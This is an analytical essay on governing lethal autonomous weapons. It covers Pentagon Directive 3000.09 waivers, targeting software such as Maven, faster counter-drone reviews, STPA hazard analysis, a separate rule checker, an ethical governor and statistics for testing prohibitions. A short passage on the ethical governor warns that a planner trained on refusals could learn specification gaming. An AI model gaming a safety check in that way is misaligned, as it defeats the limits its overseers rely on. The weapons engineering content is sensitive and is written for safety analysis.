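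The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the four officials who conduct them. A waiver removes the senior officials' check that the weapon complies with the rules on human judgement, testing, time and area, though the rules still apply. This leaves more of the checking to the service that wants the weapon. The directive sets no maximum length for a waiver.

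In section 1061 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must explain the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports that the Pentagon already had to send Congress on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

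This makes it harder to use waivers routinely without Congress noticing. But the military could use a weapon for a month before the committees heard of it, and the notice doesn't have to include the weapon's limits. Exempt weapons need no waiver, so they trigger no notice. The section also covers any later version of the directive, but if that version abolished senior review, there would be no review to waive and so no waiver to report.

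### Software that selects targets for people

The directive covers only weapon systems, as defined in a separate Pentagon dictionary. Maven, which listed the school in Minab as a target, fires nothing, so it probably isn't covered. But if a weapon itself identifies targets, ranks them or points them out to an operator, the directive counts that as a function of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's testing rules could therefore apply to code in a missile launcher but not to the same code in a headquarters.

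CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating such software as part of the weapon. It would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software commanding one. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets, so a policy that covers only the drone will miss that decision.

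Suppose a program sends 20 drones coordinates that no person chose, and the drones attack whatever is there. The drones are not semi-autonomous under the existing definition, which requires an operator to select the targets. Together, the program and the drones arguably already form an autonomous weapon, and CSIS's definition would clearly cover them. It would also cover software that attacks unless an officer objects, which is one form that the human monitoring in the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine could take.

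But the definition would not cover Maven at Minab or Lavender in Gaza, because people ordered those attacks. CSIS also writes that the directive would reach any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include Maven, but it might also include a program that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers, and senior officials could not review every such program. It might be better to apply the testing and interface rules to decision-support systems without the senior review. Developers would then have to tell users which checks the software performs and how old its data is. Some Centcom staff wrongly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

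### The overdue update

In June 2026, Memorandum 11 gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. A search of news reports and the web on 4 December 2026 found neither a replacement for the 2023 text nor any report of one. The search did not include the Pentagon's directives website, and the department has approved important documents without announcing them, as it did with the April doctrine. The update may be late, or it may be finished but unpublished.

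The White House memorandum also requires a yearly review, which could help keep limits current but could also give officials a chance to drop rules they find inconvenient.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change in the order, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul, and warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

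Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. His office says he also asked how the new text would prevent friendly-fire incidents, and whether adversaries might deliberately cause accidents to turn allies against American bases. He requested answers by 26 June.

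### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has already changed how it reviews one class of weapon, systems that detect and stop drones. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up their approval after a surge of unauthorised flights over American bases. A spokesperson for the task force in charge said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

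ExecutiveGov lists the main changes. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials are to grant interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrected version also drops a line under which a deputy general counsel would have helped coordinate a review before fielding.

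Delay does carry a risk. If a base has a 1 per cent chance of a drone attack each day, the chance of at least one attack is about 60 per cent during a 90-day wait (1 − 0.99<sup>90</sup>) and about 10 per cent during a 10-day wait. Sharing reviews also saves experts from repeating the same work.

If 50 bases rely on one shared review and the reviewers overlook a fault, all 50 have the fault. A gun that is safe at a desert base may be dangerous beside a town, and it is unclear whether different surroundings count as a different use. Many guns of this type are probably exempt from senior review, because they operate under supervision and defend bases against equipment. Legal and safety reviews are among the main checks left before these guns are fielded, and the memo shortens or shares those reviews.

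According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo does not change the rules on operational use or authorise any compromise of public safety. Two of the four causes of delay that the memo tackles are approvals to connect to military networks and to use radio frequencies. Officials could speed up both approvals without weakening any limit on what a weapon attacks.

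### The Autonomous Warfare Command and the 2027 bill

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a larger change: a new command to push drones and other autonomous systems into use across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. The command's approved mission includes helping to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems.

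The National Law Review explains that the president can create the command under existing law, but its commander needs Senate confirmation, and the budget and buying powers Hegseth described may require legislation. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate any of his own powers if Congress does not act. Directive 3000.09 applies to the whole department, so it would still bind the command.

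The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. The command might gain experience with autonomy that general testers lack. But it would also have a conflict of interest, because the organisation responsible for getting drones into service quickly would help decide whether they were ready. That risk would be smaller if the independent testing office had enough staff to oversee the command.

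The same bill would turn part of the Pentagon's policy into law. As of June, NOTUS reports, it would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it did not define. It would also have required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety tests with Congress. The House committee's version instead told the Pentagon to update its own directive and gave it more discretion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In December, the headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the bill as doubtful.

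### Would written limits slow the military down?

Supporters of speed argue that rules go out of date quickly and that enemies won't wait. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy could be out of date within six months. A CSIS paper argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every autonomous attack in Ukraine. The case for speed is strong for experiments on American ranges, which the paper recommends, and for defences against drones already flying over bases. It is weaker for weapons that search for targets far from any American force, where a few more weeks of testing are less likely to lead to American deaths and a missing limit could kill civilians.

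Critics add that accidents also cause delays. If a drone strikes an ally's convoy, that ally may close its airspace, which is one of the dangers behind Gallego's questions. Commanders may then ground every drone of the same type.

Writing down a weapon's limits takes little time compared with building it. An office could list the maximum search area, the maximum duration and the response to a lost link on one page, and attach the test results for each. Choosing the values would take longer, but commanders and engineers have to do that anyway unless they keep the software's defaults. The next version of the directive could require this page for exempt weapons too, without sending more of them to senior officials for approval.

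## How can missing limits be found and enforced?

Engineers often look for dangers by asking which parts could break, but this can overlook a missing limit, because a weapon can lack one even when every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes US Navy aircraft that were moving missiles from one place to another. In a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. The pilot followed his instructions and no component failed, but an antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

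### Searching for missing constraints

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such dangers before an accident. It treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, such as "never release a live weapon during a test". The constraint may be missing, or the software, people and organisations that should enforce it may be unable to. The analysis has four steps:

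1. List the losses to prevent, such as civilian deaths, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. Work out when each command, or its absence, would cause a hazard.
4. Work out why that might happen, and why a correct command might not take effect.

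In the third step, analysts consider four kinds of *unsafe control action*. A controller may fail to give a needed command, give a harmful one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let one last too long or stop too soon. Leveson and Thomas call these categories provably complete. But whether a command is harmful depends on the circumstances, which analysts still have to think of themselves.

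### The command "attack"

Suppose an army wants a munition that can "find and destroy 90 per cent of type X air-defence radars within 50 km". The losses to prevent are harm to civilians, harm to friendly troops and mission failure. A commander plans the mission, an operator launches the munition, and its computer sends an "attack" command to the steering and the warhead. The computer gets its information from a radar receiver, a navigation unit and a stored no-strike list.

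| Problem with the command | Example | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The munition ignores an approved radar that is guiding missiles at friendly aircraft | Attack within a set time once all conditions are met |
| Given when harmful | The radar is beside a hospital | No attack within a set distance of a listed hospital |
| Given when harmful | The signal's location is so uncertain that it may come from a nearby airport | No attack unless the location is accurate enough to tell them apart |
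| Given too early | The no-strike list is still loading | No attack until the list has loaded |
| Given too late | The radar appears after the operator's authorization has expired | No attack after expiry |
| Lasts too long | The operator withdraws approval during the dive, but the munition continues | Break off when approval is withdrawn |
| Stops too soon | The munition breaks off its dive and falls on houses with its warhead armed | Make the warhead safe before breaking off |

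The capability requirement covers only the first row. A munition without the other six limits could still destroy 90 per cent of the radars. STPA shows that some of these limits need numbers, but doesn't supply them. In the handbook's example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, several values remain "TBD" (to be determined).

In the fourth step, analysts look for causes. Suppose the munition attacks a radar beside a hospital. One likely cause is a faulty *process model*, the picture of the world on which a controller bases its commands. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons for such a fault, all of which could apply here. The list may contain the wrong coordinates. The coordinates may be right, but the software may read them in the wrong map system. A correction may arrive after launch, when the munition can't receive it. Or the information may not exist, because nobody has reported the tent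 that medics put up yesterday. Better software could fix the misread coordinates, but to protect the tent, the commander would need a smaller search area or somebody watching it.

Analysts have to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may fail. For example, jamming may block an abort command.

### How well does the analysis work?

The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to assess the safety of its missile defences, which combined several separately developed systems. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains the work using a fictional interceptor. Its "fire enable" command makes a launch station ready to accept launch orders. The software sends this command if an operator declares "weapons free" while the system is tracking at least one object.

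Operators could choose when tracks became inactive, for example after a period without radar contact or after a confirmed interception. But nobody had properly considered what would happen if an operator deselected every option. Old tracks would then stay active indefinitely, and an accidental "weapons free" would make the launch station ready to fire with no threat in the sky, even though every component was working as intended. The example shows how STPA finds a missing limit. It doesn't show how many such limits the agency found in its real systems, because the interceptor is fictional.

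Leveson and Thomas claim that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found, plus others they missed, at much lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and they mainly cite presentations at MIT workshops as support. Leveson wrote in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that the car industry was using such methods widely, while defence was only starting to. An MIT thesis, *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* (2013), applied the theory behind STPA to the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. That is a weaker test than finding a danger in advance, because the analyst already knew the outcome.

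### A row for every prohibition

Once analysts have found the limits, a traceability table can help keep them from getting lost during development. The table links each requirement to the design element that meets it and the test that checks it. Each prohibition needs its own row, because a table that lists only capabilities shows no gap when a prohibition is missing.

| Prohibition | Harm it prevents | Design element | Test |
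|---|---|---|---|
| No attack near a listed hospital | Deaths of patients and staff | Distance check | Targets just inside and just outside the limit |
| No attack on an uncertain location | Strike on an airport | Receiver's estimate of its own error | **None** |
| No attack before the list loads | Strike on any listed place | Refusal when data are missing | Start-up with the list removed |
| No attack after authorization expires | Strike in conditions nobody has reviewed | Expiry time | Clock set past expiry |
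| No continued attack after approval is withdrawn | Strike on a target the operator wants to spare | Abort command | Abort with a working link; **none under jamming** |
| No breaking off with an armed warhead | Explosion among houses | **None** | **None** |

A reviewer who knew nothing about radar could see that three rows are incomplete. If a programmer later changes the distance check, the first row shows which test to repeat. The table can also be read backwards, from commands to hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise that an unsafe command with no link to a listed hazard may mean the analysts have missed a hazard.

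A full table can still be wrong. It has no row for a prohibition that nobody thought of, such as one covering a ship's navigation radar that uses the same signal. A test may be too easy, or the engineers may have run it on an earlier version of the software. The links also don't show whether assumptions about the world are true. Leveson argues that manufacturers must tell their customers what their safety analysis assumed about the conditions of use. An extra column could list these assumptions, such as the distance check's assumption that each hospital is within 50 metres of its listed position, so that a buyer in another country would know what to verify.

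### A checker outside the model

A trained model is a poor place to keep a prohibition, because nobody can read the rule in the model's weights and retraining may change it. Developers can put a separate program, here called a checker, between the model and the firing circuit. The model proposes an attack, and the circuit fires only if the checker permits it. The logic is short:

```
if any required data are missing or out of date:  REFUSE
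if the target is outside the search area:         REFUSE
if the target is too close to a protected place:  REFUSE
if the strike would come after the time limit:    REFUSE
if the target type is not on the approved list:   REFUSE
if no valid authorization covers the attack:      REFUSE
otherwise:                                        PERMIT
```

*Taming Killer Robots* (Cook, 2019) proposes judging human control over a weapon by time, geography and discernment. Cook, a US Air Force officer, considers "meaningful human control" a useless standard unless it is defined more precisely. The checker can enforce limits on time and geography directly. For discernment, it has only the target type, which normally comes from the trained model, so if the model labels an ambulance "rocket launcher", the checker accepts the label. A second sensor could help if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

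The checker is easier to test than the model because it is simpler. The five conditions after the line about missing data can each pass, fail or lack data, which gives 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combinations. The checker should permit an attack in only one of them. Testers can try all 243, then check the boundaries, such as targets just inside and just outside the search area. They can't test a model that takes in camera images this completely.

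However, the checker can apply its rules correctly to inaccurate data. Suppose it enforces a minimum distance of 500 metres between a target and a hospital, and a hospital stands 100 metres east of an enemy radar. If the map places the hospital 600 metres too far east, the checker calculates a distance of 700 metres and permits the attack. The first line of the program does not block the attack because all the required data are present.

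A stale no-strike list can also leave a limit missing. If a clinic moved into an empty school last week and nobody reported it, the list has no entry for it. The list would still pass a check for out-of-date data if the army issued it this morning, because the date on the file doesn't show when anyone last looked at the neighbourhood. Dating each entry wouldn't help either, because the clinic has no entry.

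A better system would record when each part of the map was last surveyed and block attacks where the survey was too old. Suppose a search area contains 400 map squares and an analyst needs 15 minutes to survey each one. A weekly survey would take 100 hours, the full-time work of two or three people. Without those people, the system would either block most attacks or rely on old surveys.

Blocking an action when data are missing can also cause harm. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software prevented pilots from using reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, while the aircraft was in the air. On a very wet runway, the wheels skidded over the water and the software did not detect the landing, so the pilots could not use reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the runway. If a missing file stopped a gun from defending a ship against missiles, the crew might die. In that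 case, a person should probably be able to override the checker. For a munition searching far from friendly troops, blocking the attack is usually safer, as long as the warhead ends up harmless.

### The ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a separate module, the governor, that intercepts proposed attacks and restricts them according to the law of war and the rules of engagement. Each constraint includes a logical formula. When the governor intervenes, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and warns the operator of a possible violation.

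This feedback is useful if it leads to a new plan with, say, a safer direction of attack. It could also lead to specification gaming if developers later train the planner to get more of its proposals accepted. Keeping refusals out of the training data would reduce that risk.

Arkin and colleagues built a prototype and demonstrated it in simulation. The simulation showed that software could apply the constraints it was given, but not that a weapon could obtain the facts needed to apply them on a battlefield. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he said.

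### Recognising protected symbols

Galliott and Scholz propose a narrower system called MinAI. People would still order attacks, but the weapon would suppress an attack if it recognised a protected symbol or place, a sign of surrender, or people who were out of the fight. MinAI would not judge whether an attack was ethical overall. Its constraints would be hard-coded, so it would have less to interpret than an ethical governor. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott argues that fears about speculative AI have discouraged people from making current weapons more lawful.

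Checking for a red cross is easier than calculating whether civilian deaths would be excessive, and adding this check to an existing guided missile would not require the missile to select targets. Ordinary detection software could probably find a red cross in a clear picture, but a missile would have to find it through smoke and at speed, early enough to steer somewhere safe.

A munition that carries only a radio receiver cannot detect a painted cross. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes a marking that different kinds of sensor could detect, and considers encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. Galliott and Scholz also include beacons among the signs of surrender. Detecting such a signal could stop an attack, but a missing signal could not be grounds for attacking, because a medic's beacon may have a flat battery. Medical units might also hesitate to carry beacons that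 reveal their position to an enemy who ignores the law.

### Designs that start from the law

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, go further and outline a system that would apply the law at every stage of targeting. They express proportionality as

H / M ≤ p

where H is the expected harm to civilians, M is the military advantage and p is the highest acceptable ratio. If several attacks meet the test, another formula selects the one with the lowest H/M.

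The formulas are simple, but they depend on numbers that are hard to justify. Suppose a large bomb would kill ten civilians for an advantage scored at 100, and a small one would kill five for an advantage scored at 48. The ratios are 0.100 and 0.104, so the formula selects the large bomb. Scoring the small bomb's advantage at 51 would lower its ratio to 0.098 and reverse the choice. The law provides no method for scoring military advantage or setting p, and a commander could hardly defend the difference between 48 and 51. Kwik and colleagues present the system as hypothetical and don't say whether anyone could build it.

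A more recent proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), would register each AI system to a legally responsible person and attach machine-readable legal instruments to it. Software would evaluate these instruments before the system acted. The proposal covers businesses and governments generally, but its defence section turns a mission plan into one of these instruments. This could strengthen the authorization line in the checker by showing who granted permission and whether they had the power to do so, though it would not show whether the building at the approved coordinates was a school. The proposal has not been tested in the field, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

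### Testing for prohibited behaviour

A test of a prohibition has to give the weapon an opportunity to break it. Three hundred launches over empty desert don't show whether a weapon would avoid a hospital. Testers need scenarios in which a radar stands just inside the forbidden distance from a protected site, the no-strike list is missing, or an authorization expires during the dive. STPA can supply these scenarios, because each unsafe command identified in its third step describes one. The tests should also include lawful targets, because otherwise a munition that never attacked would get a perfect score.

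If 300 independent trials of a munition produce no violations, its true violation rate could still be just under 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (the 3/n rule; 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049). At that rate, an army that used the munition 2,000 times in similar situations could expect about 20 violations. A munition with a true rate of one in 1,000 would complete the 300 trials without a violation 74 per cent of the time.

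The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers fly through the same ten scenes 30 times each, and the software behaves identically every time, they have only ten independent results. Ten trials without a violation are consistent with a violation rate as high as 26 per cent. A single violation in 300 independent trials raises the upper limit on that rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. If engineers then fix the fault and repeat only the failed trial, they cannot claim 300 trials without a violation, because the other 299 results come from the old software.

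*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. The same criticism applies to a manufacturer who advertises one reliability figure for all conditions. A useful test report would give separate results for each prohibition and setting, with the number of trials behind each result.

### Costs, enemy tricks and false assurance

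The analysis these procedures require need not take long. If a munition has 20 commands, and analysts consider five situations for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action for each command, they have 400 cases. At half an hour per case, one person could finish in 200 hours, or five working weeks. The tests would cost more. Running 300 trials for each of the six prohibitions in the traceability table would use up 1,800 munitions if each trial destroyed one, which would cost $90 million at an invented price of $50,000 each. Testers can save most of that by using simulators or by carrying the munition under an aircraft and recording what it would have attacked, though neither method tests the last part of the dive.

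The cost also depends on when the work starts. Pereira and colleagues note that a late assessment leaves less flexibility to change the design.

Another objection is that an enemy can exploit fixed limits, for example by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck or broadcasting a stolen beacon signal. The law prohibits misuse of the red cross, but an army that expects to get away with it may do it anyway. Authentication would make electronic signals harder to fake, although an enemy might still capture a genuine beacon. If the system refuses to attack, a commander can investigate and, if the attack would be lawful, use another weapon, but a mobile launcher may escape in the meantime. Commanders have to decide whether protecting real hospitals is worth losing some targets, and they can adjust some limits if an enemy starts to exploit them.

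Enemies can also interfere with the checker's data. A false satellite-navigation signal could make a munition outside its search area appear to be inside it. Leveson and Thomas recommend asking how an adversary might fake, block or delay each piece of information a controller uses. To catch a false navigation signal, the checker might compare the satellite position with the distance and direction flown, and block the attack if they disagree.

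False assurance is harder to prevent. Officers may treat "PERMIT" as a finding that an attack is lawful, when it means only that the checker found no objection in its data. The screen could instead read "no listed objection found" and show the date of the last survey. Clear wording may not be enough if the checker also changes how commanders use the weapon. If it halved the chance of a wrongful strike on each launch, but commanders then felt safe enough to launch three times as often near civilians, the number of wrongful strikes would rise by 50 per cent. An army should therefore approve any expansion of the weapon's use into populated areas separately from the checker's installation, using test results from similar places.
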